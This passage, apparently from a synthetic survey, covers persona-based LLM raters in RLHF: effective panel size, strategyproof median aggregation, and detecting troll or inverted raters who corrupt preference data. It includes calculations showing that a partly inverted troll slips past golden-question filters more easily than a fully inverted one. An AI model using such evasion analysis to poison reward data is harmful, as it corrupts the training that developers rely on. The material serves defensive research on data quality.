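Kohli estimates that ten human annotators, treated as interchangeable, would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence and story tasks. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be a consistent reading that most annotators did not choose.

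Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 judges and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure. They argue that the effective number depends on the purpose. The panel estimated the whole spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 random human labels would. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. They also found that replacing one or two judges in small panels could improve both variety and accuracy. The judges they removed were individually among the best but largely repeated one another's answers.

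### Personas that share a model

Personas played by one language model may be less independent than these judges, because they share all of its training. In the extreme case, the model ignores its personas, and the developer is in effect asking one rater the same question many times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this case without personas. They asked each of seven models ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten replies were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent replies.

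Some models nearly ignore a persona. In *SLMJury* (2026), six personas designed to mislead a judge changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.08%, while one lenient persona lowered the accuracy of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2 percentage points. These judges were marking answers right or wrong, which leaves less room for personal taste than rating how much one likes an answer.

The most direct measurement comes from *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026). Three models each played 31 personas, among them a taxi driver, a pirate and a postcolonial critic, and decided which of two stories was more like a third. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among personas on the same model was 0.73, 0.72 and 0.49 for the three models. Agreement was 0.42 across all 93 combinations of persona and model,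 and 0.33 among human annotators.

The personas' errors correlated at 0.39 on average among those with a professional method of analysis and at 0.46 among the everyday characters. By the formula above, 31 personas this correlated would be equivalent to 2.1 to 2.5 independent votes. A majority vote of all the personas on one model still beat the average single persona by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and pooling the three models did slightly better than the best of them alone. Ratings of chatbot answers may show the same pattern, but nobody seems to have measured the effective size of a persona panel on that task.

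The closer together the honest personas' scores are, the less a minority of trolls can move the median. But the median does not reduce a bias that the model gives to all its personas, such as a preference for bold text.

### Raters who exaggerate to get their way

Some raters may misreport because they care about the result. Suppose five people honestly score an answer 6, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the developer uses the mean, which is 8. The first person thinks 6 is right and can pull the mean down to 6.8 by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, which is also 8, reporting 0 leaves it at 8. This person can move the median only by reporting more than 8, which would raise it to 9 at most and take it further from 6. Social choice theorists call a rule strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying.

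Training a chatbot is harder to protect, because its answers have many features and a rater can lie about one to gain on another. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, restated here as a choice between two chatbots. Rater 1 values only rigour and rater 2 only brevity. Chatbot A offers 0.5 units of each, while chatbot B offers 0.75 of rigour and no brevity. If both raters are honest, the totals are 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike brevity as much as rater 2 likes it, A's total falls to 0.5 and the developer picks B. Rater 1 then gains 0.25 units and rater 2 loses 0.5.

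Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such rater can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that complete protection can greatly reduce the raters' average satisfaction. With k raters, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best chatbot would give, or one fourteenth with fourteen raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

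They therefore add assumptions and settle for approximate protection. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) Each model gives a weight to every feature of an answer.
2. Work out the range of weights that is consistent with each rater's comparisons.
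3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights. Since each weight could lie anywhere in its range, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favourable medians in that set.

With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The limit also depends on how well a rater's comparisons cover every chatbot the developer might train, including those it would train only if a rater lied.

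The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and honest choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer must also be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. A rater then cannot gain on rigour by lying about brevity, because there is no trade-off between the two. Real features often conflict, since an answer can hardly be both very detailed and very short.

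The number of features also matters. A reward model built on a language model may use thousands, far too many to estimate from 100 comparisons per persona. The ten judge scores in the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues would be more workable.

The price of this protection is a worse fit to the average preference. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the shortfall in average satisfaction is at most about

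√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using a median to estimate a mean, and the second from errors in estimating each rater's weights. Doubling the number of raters shrinks the first term by 29% but doubles the second, unless each rater also supplies four times as many comparisons.

The first term can vanish only if the mean and median preferences are equal in the wider population. If 60% of people are indifferent to lists and 40% give them a weight of 1, the mean weight is 0.4 and the median is 0, no matter how many people take part. With a median, the preferences of a large minority of honest raters can therefore have no effect on the result.

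Other researchers describe similar trade-offs. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that a median gives workers a reason to be truthful but causes a lasting loss of accuracy, because it cannot give full weight to the most accurate worker. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also treats full strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one rater chosen at random. No rater gains by lying under this rule, but if a troll is chosen, the troll alone determines the outcome.

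Personas have no stake in the chatbot, so this kind of lying is mainly a concern with human raters. But the person who writes the personas may have a stake and can write more than one. The guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues covers only a rater who lies alone, so it doesn't prevent someone who controls eight of fourteen personas from setting the median.

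## Telling a corrupted rater from one who disagrees

Filters, reliability scores and medians all reduce the influence of raters who differ from the rest. This makes sense for trolls, but it also discounts honest personas with unusual tastes, who can have the same agreement rate as a troll. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at which items each rater disagrees on, with whom, and whether the rater would disagree again if asked the same question.

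### Three kinds of conflict

Some raters contradict themselves, and the simplest way to detect this is to show a rater the same pair of answers twice. If random slips reverse a share e of the rater's picks, the two picks match with probability (1 − e)² + e². This probability is 82% when e is 10%, and 50% for a rater who guesses. Another test looks for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a rater who guesses produces a cycle a quarter of the time. An inverted rater passes both tests because reversing every pick keeps the picks consistent and only changes the ranking from A, B, C to C, B, A.

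Repeating a prompt exactly is a weak test for personas, because a language model that always picks its most probable output will usually give the same answer. The developer can instead swap the order of the two answers being compared. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) swapped the order in half of their tests in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*.

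When two raters give opposite judgments of the same item, you can't tell from their labels alone who is at fault. The test is whether the item has a right answer, and often it doesn't. In human preference data, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many such conflicts to format, personal taste, or whether the chatbot should have refused to answer.

Finally, raters may split into the same groups on item after item. A developer can test for this by checking whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders, and whether they still do on new items. New items are needed because grouping raters by their past agreement guarantees agreement on the old ones.

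*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. This distinction is enough to identify raters who guess, but not trolls, because their errors are as systematic as an honest minority's preferences.

### Four raters with the same agreement rate

Suppose a panel of fourteen personas compares eight pairs of answers. In four pairs, one answer is right and the other is wrong, as with the stain-removal tips and the boiling water and bleach. The other four pairs offer the same advice in a short and a long version. Ten personas choose the right answers and the short versions. The table shows the other four.

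| Persona | Factual pairs | Length pairs | Agreement with the majority | Closest match on the panel | Same pick when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 4 right | 4 long | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Therapist | 4 right | 4 long | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Troll | 4 wrong | 4 short | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 100% |
| Guesser | 2 right, 2 wrong | 2 short, 2 long | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

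The troll votes against its own preferences. It likes long answers, so it votes for short ones, as the majority does. A filter based on agreement would treat all four personas alike. Repeating a question identifies only the guesser, while the factual pairs identify the troll. The novelist and the therapist get every fact right and always agree with each other, which suggests a shared taste.

Without the factual pairs, agreement within a group would not be enough to identify a troll, because a second copy of the troll would match the first on all eight. A subtler troll could get the facts right and choose the long version every time to annoy the majority. Its labels would be identical to the novelist's and would have the same effect on the reward model, so no analysis of the labels could separate the two. The developer would have to decide whether a preference for long answers should count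 at all.

### How often people contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two sets of human ratings for self-contradiction. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset was designed as a repeat test, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two ratings as a conflict, and found conflicts in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

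Many of the 136 conflicting pairs in PRISM were not true repeats. Only 65 had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and only 44 also came from the same chatbot. Those 44 are the clearest evidence. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at that moment. Most of the rest looked like mistakes, such as a high score for a reply that just repeated the question.

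PluriHarms compared ratings for seven pairs of similar requests. Three pairs were the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the first version also scored 15 points higher on average, so raters may have read the two differently. In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, and 7.9% of the ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

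### What the filter removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels in PluriHarms. For this they used a different measure. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from the same person's scores)

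A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar scores to requests on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the scores vary as much within the theme as across random requests.

People with below-median ratios rated the requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than people with above-median ratios did. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by that amount and reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

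The details in the paper's appendix imply smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To get the verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful. Drawing from the consistent half instead of from everyone flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing from the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, with 64% at the three middle levels of harm.

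It is harder to say whether the filter improved the data or only changed which raters remained, because a consistent rater can still have a high ratio. Suppose there are five requests about weapons and five about office gossip, each set ranging from mild to severe. A strict rater gives all the weapons requests 100 and all the gossip 0. A lenient rater agrees about the gossip but gives 100 only to the two worst weapons requests and 0 to the other three. Both apply a clear standard, but the strict rater's ratio is 0 for both themes, while the lenient rater's ratio for weapons is about 1.7. A filter that kept only the strict rater would raise the mean score from 35 to 50 without removing any careless labels.

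This effect and careless rating may each account for some of the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between people's inconsistency and their mean harm rating. The filter removed lenient judgments, some of which were probably sincere. It probably did not remove a particular demographic group, since age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a person's ratio.

The paper leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model. A better test would filter raters by true repeats and compare the result with dropping the same number at random.

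### Sincere raters under strain

An honest rater may also judge differently after a week of distressing material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, for example towards replies that comfort the user and offer unconditional validation. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall rate of choosing that reply rises by fδ.

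With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the best-fitting reward difference is 0.12, less than a third of the bonus produced when 20% of raters were list-lovers. With β = 0.1, as in that example, this difference would still in theory multiply the odds of the comforting reply by 3.3.

As with any shared bias, hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

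All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They propose an audit of how chatbots reply to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. They also plan a pilot on three training stages of one open model, which would test only whether the measurements work. To show that strain was the cause, researchers would need a controlled experiment or records of what each rater had been exposed to.

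A strained rater could pass a repeat test within one session, so the repeats would need to be on different days and after different kinds of work. Personas don't build up strain over a working week, but earlier items left in a persona's prompt might influence its later ratings in a similar way. A developer can avoid this by starting each rating with a fresh prompt.

### Does filtering protect the model or silence minorities?

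Supporters of filtering cite the damage that corrupted labels do to reward models. Opponents reply that filtering by agreement removes honest minorities as well as trolls. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets and provides evidence for both sides.

| Dataset | Users | Agreement with the majority |
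|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models | 33% to 93% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users with set tastes | 51% to 59% |
| TL;DR | 5 human raters of summaries | 81% to 87% |

Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one who agrees with the majority less than 50% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences failed to predict the choices of a user who agreed 33% of the time, while a model trained only on that user's choices predicted them well. The six simulated users in P-SOUPS agreed with the majority only slightly more often than chance, but their choices were also predictable, and personalised models improved most on this dataset. A filter that required 60% agreement would have removed all six.

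These results show that a rater with a low agreement rate can still have a clear preference, but not that the preference is sincere. An inverted rater would also count as a minority user, and a separate reward model would learn its choices just as well.

The human data give less reason to worry about silencing dissenters, because the five raters of summaries mostly agreed and most personalised methods did about as well as the pooled model. Dong and colleagues also took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the two artificial datasets and hardly changed with the human one. Because the users in the artificial datasets were not people, this is weak evidence that real dissenters would make a model less safe.

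A filter also needs a standard to compare raters with, and a language model is a poor one when people are divided. Radharapu and colleagues collected questions without a consensus, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and tested five models from 2023 and 2024. The models usually took no side on questions of taste when asked directly and given "debatable" as an option. When they instead judged two answers that argued for opposite sides, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 72 to 96 percentage points. These verdicts may partly have favored the better argument, since the models took reasoning and presentation into account. Even so, a developer who checked raters against such a judge would mark half the public wrong on an evenly split question.

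*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how to treat disagreement by how subjective the task is. The same principle can apply to single items. If a developer scores raters only on items with a right answer, a filter based on those scores removes the troll but keeps the novelist, whose preference about length isn't scored. This doesn't help when people dispute whether a right answer exists, as they often do about harm. Any filter then favours one side, and the developer should say which one and why.

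### Evidence that separates the cases

Repeating items is a cheap way to check whether a rater is consistent. For human raters, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. If raters must give the same answer both times on at least 15 of 20 repeated comparisons, someone who guesses passes 2% of the time, and a rater who matches 90% of the time fails 1% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can be perfectly consistent and still judge by the wrong standard.

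Factual items, used as golden questions, can catch a consistent troll if the developer also measures how badly a rater fails. A persona of a ten-year-old may not know that bleach ruins wool. If it guesses, it will get about half the factual pairs right, but an inverted rater will do far worse. On 20 factual pairs, an inverted rater who is right 10% of the time has a 99% chance of getting five or fewer right, while a guesser has a 2% chance.

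Reward models are also a more useful check on prompts with a single correct answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and at 0.57 on prompts with several. The test included only 44 single-answer prompts.

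When there is no right answer, raters' stated reasons help separate errors from disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people labelled how two sentences were related and explained each label. Later they judged whether the explanations supported the labels. A label counted as an error only if the person who gave it rejected every explanation for it, so a minority label was not an error if that person still accepted a reason for it. *EVADE* (2025) applies a similar idea with explanations from language models.

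In the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, the raters already wrote a sentence or two of analysis before each score. A novelist who marks down a short answer for its lack of description is clearly following her persona, but a rater that calls an answer accurate and useful and then scores it 2 should be inspected. A plausible reason is still only weak evidence that a score is sincere, because a language model can write one for almost any score.

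Judging raters by their agreement with their own group gives minorities some protection from being mistaken for careless raters. If two groups disagree on 20% of items, a careful member of the minority agrees with the majority 80% of the time. So does a majority member who guesses at random on 40% of two-choice items. A method that assumes one right answer cannot easily distinguish these two raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) therefore estimates a separate right answer for each group, along with how often each rater is careless.

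They tested this on 150 simulated raters without personas, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority. The estimates of each rater's care correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a method that assumes one right answer. With real human ratings, models trained on the cleaned labels predicted politeness judgments better, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

The method requires knowing each rater's group and having enough raters in each group. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to infer its opinion with 92% accuracy. At 10%, which is one or two personas in a panel of fourteen, fifteen labels per item were too few. The simulated bad raters answered at random, so the test did not include trolls. If a developer placed several inverted raters in a group of their own, the method would treat their reversed answers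 as that group's honest view.

Personas played by the same language model tend to agree, so a developer should group them by their descriptions before looking at any labels, and check whether the same division appears when a second model plays them.

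## Whether persona raters, and persona trolls, behave like people

Results from experiments with corrupted personas apply to real raters only if the personas rate as people do. Honest personas should disagree about as often as honest people, and over the same answers, and troll personas should misrate in the way human trolls do. Researchers have compared simulated raters with particular people, but they have studied simulated trolls mainly in conversations and games that involve no rating.

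### Copying one person's judgments

The July 2026 study *PERSONAJUDGE* tried to predict how individual people would judge chatbot answers. Thirty-two professional annotators made 4,200 judgments in total. Half of the judgments were about which of two answers was more helpful and half were about which was more harmless, and annotators could always choose "neutral". They later watched replays of their screens and explained aloud how they had decided.

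Each simulated rater's prompt contained one to eight of a real person's past judgments and no persona description. Some versions added the person's spoken explanations or a log of their clicks and mouse movements. The model then predicted the same person's choices on 60 other pairs.

| Simulated rater | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
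| Four models, no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Four models with examples, average of all versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The largest gain, 9.9 percentage points, comes from the recommended version out of 64, and choosing the best of many versions usually overstates its gain a little. The average gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points. The explanations helped most, but each took about five minutes to collect, compared with under a minute for a judgment. The click logs often made the predictions worse.

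Some of the gain came from using the right person's examples, which beat examples from someone else by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the simulations did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most common label.

People who often disagreed with the group were the hardest to simulate. The correlation between a person's disagreement rate and the simulation's accuracy was −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. People who often chose "neutral" were also hard to simulate, especially on helpfulness. The annotators disagreed with the majority on 20% to 23% of items, and the simulations were right on about 36% of those items, barely better than guessing.

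The researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs again, so some of the errors may reflect people's inconsistency. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But if simulations miss dissent, a panel of them will be more uniform than the people it represents. Upravitelev and colleagues found this uniformity among personas that ran on one model and compared stories.

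When simulated raters agree with each other more than people do, trolls look easy to separate from honest raters. Suppose a filter removes anyone who disagrees with the majority on at least ten of 50 items. If honest simulated raters disagree 10% of the time, the filter removes 2.5% of them. If honest people disagree 20% of the time, the same filter removes 56% of them. A developer who chose the cut-off using the simulated panel would not see this problem until they used the filter on people.

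### What a persona description changes

Most simulated raters rely on a description instead of a person's past judgments. Researchers still dispute how much such descriptions affect a model's labels, according to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025). Fröhling and colleagues ran a toxicity experiment comparing 1,000 personas with 1,000 runs of the same model without a persona. Agreement with the human majority varied far more among the personas than among the runs without one. On average, personas made the Mistral model agree less with people and the Qwen model slightly more.

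More variety is useful only if it resembles the variety among people. To test this, the team inserted either "black" or "conservative" into neutral descriptions. Sap and colleagues had earlier found that conservative annotators were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African-American English toxic. Black annotators had rated anti-Black posts as more toxic than white annotators did.

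The added words barely changed the average ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen's Black personas gave posts in African-American English an average toxicity rating of 3.39, and its conservative personas gave them 3.43. For anti-Black posts, the averages were 4.69 and 4.61. Both differences were in the expected direction, but only Qwen's effects on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. Mistral's averages for anti-Black posts differed in the opposite direction, at 4.51 for Black personas and 4.58 for conservative ones.

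Differences on single posts were sometimes much larger. On one post that used a reclaimed slur as a friendly greeting, Qwen's Black personas scored toxicity 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. Conservative human annotators had also judged such posts more harshly, so the persona descriptions reproduced some human differences on the kinds of posts where they occur. Fröhling and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2025 that persona effects match differences among people, but the averages in their 2024 preprint support this only weakly.

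Descriptions of hostile or critical people had no consistent effect. With Mistral, the personas that agreed least with the human majority were often "competitive" or against something. With Qwen, "critical" and "skeptical" personas were among those that agreed most. A developer can't assume that a persona that sounds disagreeable will rate badly, or that it will rate the same way on another model.

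### Trolls in conversation

In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, each language model in an online discussion had a 30% chance of being told to act as a troll, and the others did not know who the trolls were. The paper describes the trolls' speech as sometimes "stereotypical and unsubtle". This fits the exaggerated toxicity that Nudo and colleagues found when they modelled agents on real users.

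The other participants were unrealistic too. They ignored the trolls until the researchers told them to respond to toxic comments. With that instruction, hostility appeared even in discussions without trolls, and it increased with the number of trolls. For four of the six models, the instruction also made the variety of comments within a discussion less like the variety in human discussions.

These findings concern only what trolls write. No study seems to have compared the ratings of simulated and human trolls.

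### Trolls as teammates

Another experiment used less obvious trolls. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four language-model agents cooked soup in a video game while talking in a shared chat. In most conditions, a hidden prompt made one player a troll who broke the rules of cooperation about 30% of the time. These trolls were teammates rather than raters, and the other players could watch what they did.

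The table describes the three trolls. It gives the share of games in which a teammate directed a correction at the troll, and the share in which the same message also described what was wrong.

| Troll | Behaviour | Correction aimed at the troll | Correction that also describes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | Promises one task in the chat and does another | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | Takes over other players' tasks | 88% | 54% |
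| Disruptor | Leaves half-finished food on out-of-the-way tables | 97% | 31% |

The high figures in the third column overstate how well the teams recognised trolls. A message such as "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" counts as a correction, although the speaker may just think Player 2 is slow. In 64 of the 90 games with a Disruptor, teammates repeated a request at least once without adding information. The Disruptor did the most damage and went unnoticed the longest, because its effects appeared several steps after its actions.

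Heo and colleagues also told some teams to work out who was causing each problem and to confront that player. In games with a Disruptor, the instruction raised average output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In games without a troll, it lowered average output from 8.0 to 5.0 because players blamed one another for ordinary delays.

Two of these trolls have rough counterparts among raters. A rater whose written analysis contradicts its score resembles the Reneger, and a developer can spot the contradiction in a single label. A rater with a slight bias against lists is more like the Disruptor, because its bias shows only over many labels. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that the detection rate for one kind of troll is weak evidence of the rate for another.

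### Why obvious trolls flatter a detector

A detector tested on crude trolls may perform much worse against careful ones. Suppose honest raters get 80% of golden questions right, and a developer removes anyone who gets at least 17 out of 50 wrong. A troll who reverses a share q of its labels gets a share 0.2 + 0.6q of the golden questions wrong. The last column of the table multiplies q by the chance that the troll is not removed.

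| Share of labels reversed | Expected wrong answers out of 50 | Chance of removal | Reversed labels left per 100 supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 10 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 13 | 13% | 9 |
| 20% | 16 | 43% | 11 |
| 50% | 25 | 99% | less than 1 |
| 100% | 40 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The filter usually misses a troll who reverses a fifth of its labels, and this troll leaves more reversed labels in the data than any other in the table. A test with fully inverted raters would miss this problem and suggest that the filter is nearly perfect. Without a filter, the troll does less harm than a fully inverted rater, but with the filter it does more. Many published tests use trolls that are easy to catch. Ilagan's scripted trolls, for instance, reversed 80% or 95% of their labels.

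Exaggerated language also makes simulated trolls easier to detect, but only if the detector uses the raters' written reasons and not just their scores. A simulated troll may state its hostility in those reasons, whereas a person trying to avoid detection would not.

Simulated trolls can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a model told to play a troll still rates most answers honestly, a detector that does not flag it has made no serious mistake, but the test will count a miss. To avoid this, a developer could have each persona rate the same answers with and without the troll instruction. The difference would show how much the persona misrates, and the developer could then report detection rates separately for mild and severe misrating.

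### Correcting personas with human ratings

Personas that imitate people poorly can still be useful if a developer also has some human ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) combines persona ratings with human ratings to estimate the average score that a chosen group of people would give a chatbot.

The method uses two sets of data. The target set describes the people and answers the developer cares about, but has only persona ratings. The source set has both persona and human ratings, but its human raters may differ from the target group, and some may have skipped items. The estimate is

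(average of m over the target set) + (average of w × (y − m) over the source set)

Here y is a human rating, and m is a model's prediction of that rating from the rater's characteristics, the answer and the persona's rating. The weight w is zero if the person gave no rating. Otherwise, it is the ratio of the frequency of this kind of rater and answer in the target set to that in the source set, divided by the chance that such a person completes the rating.

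Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 30 and half are older. The younger users would give the stain-removal tips an 8 and the older ones a 6, so the right average is 7. Among the human raters, 80% are under 30, and all of them complete the task, so their unweighted average is 7.6. Weighting each younger rater by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 corrects the average to 7. If the prediction model copies personas that rate accurately for younger people but give a 9 for older people, its predictions average 8.5 across the chatbot's users.

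| Predictions (younger, older) | Weights (younger, older) | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 8, 9 | Right: 0.625, 2.5 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 7.0 |
| Right: 8, 6 | Wrong: 1, 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Wrong: 8, 9 | Wrong: 1, 1 | 8.5 | −0.6 | 7.9 |

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct. Its confidence intervals are valid only if the errors in both shrink as the data grow and the product of those errors shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the size of the target set. Good weights can therefore compensate for rough predictions, and vice versa.

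Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, conversations from PRISM and safety ratings from DICES. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, so only the DICES test used real people's judgments. In most tests, the team made the persona ratings by adding a shift and noise to the reference ratings. Averaged over all settings, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value 93% of the time on PRISM and 86% on DICES. The rates were 66% and 40% for an existing method that also combines the two kinds of rating but ignores differences between the source and target sets. Intervals based on persona ratings alone never contained the correct value.

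On PRISM and DICES, the intervals became reliable once the artificial persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the reference ratings. When actual models played personas on DICES, their ratings had correlations of only 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.43 for GPT-5. Several models still gave results about as good as those from artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

### Which kinds of misrating the correction covers

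The method's assumptions allow for a persona that deliberately misrates, because its rating can be any function of the rater's characteristics and the answer, plus independent noise. If a persona adds two points to everything, the prediction model can learn to subtract them. If a persona is inverted, the model can learn that a high persona score means a low human score. The model can also correct for a persona that rejects lists if people have rated enough lists.

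However, the persona must misrate in the same way in both sets. If someone added troll personas only to the target set, the human ratings would not reveal the change.

The method also makes assumptions about people. Raters with the same recorded characteristics must judge the same answer alike, on average, in the source and target groups. Every kind of rater and answer in the target set must have some chance of appearing in the source set with a human rating. Among people with the same characteristics, those who skip an answer must not differ in their opinion of it from those who rate it. If older people skip upsetting answers more often, the weights can correct for that, but they can't correct for people skipping an answer because they dislike it.

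The method does not protect against people who deliberately misrate, because it treats human ratings as the truth. If 10% of the source raters invert their ratings and honest raters would give an answer an 8, the human average is 7.4. The method will then wrongly adjust even perfect personas towards 7.4. The framework also allows estimating the median human rating, which would reduce the effect of a minority of trolls.

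A developer could first use golden questions to remove the human trolls. The method would then estimate what the honest members of the target group think. But if the filter also removed sincere dissenters, the weights could not restore their views unless the recorded characteristics predicted who dissented.
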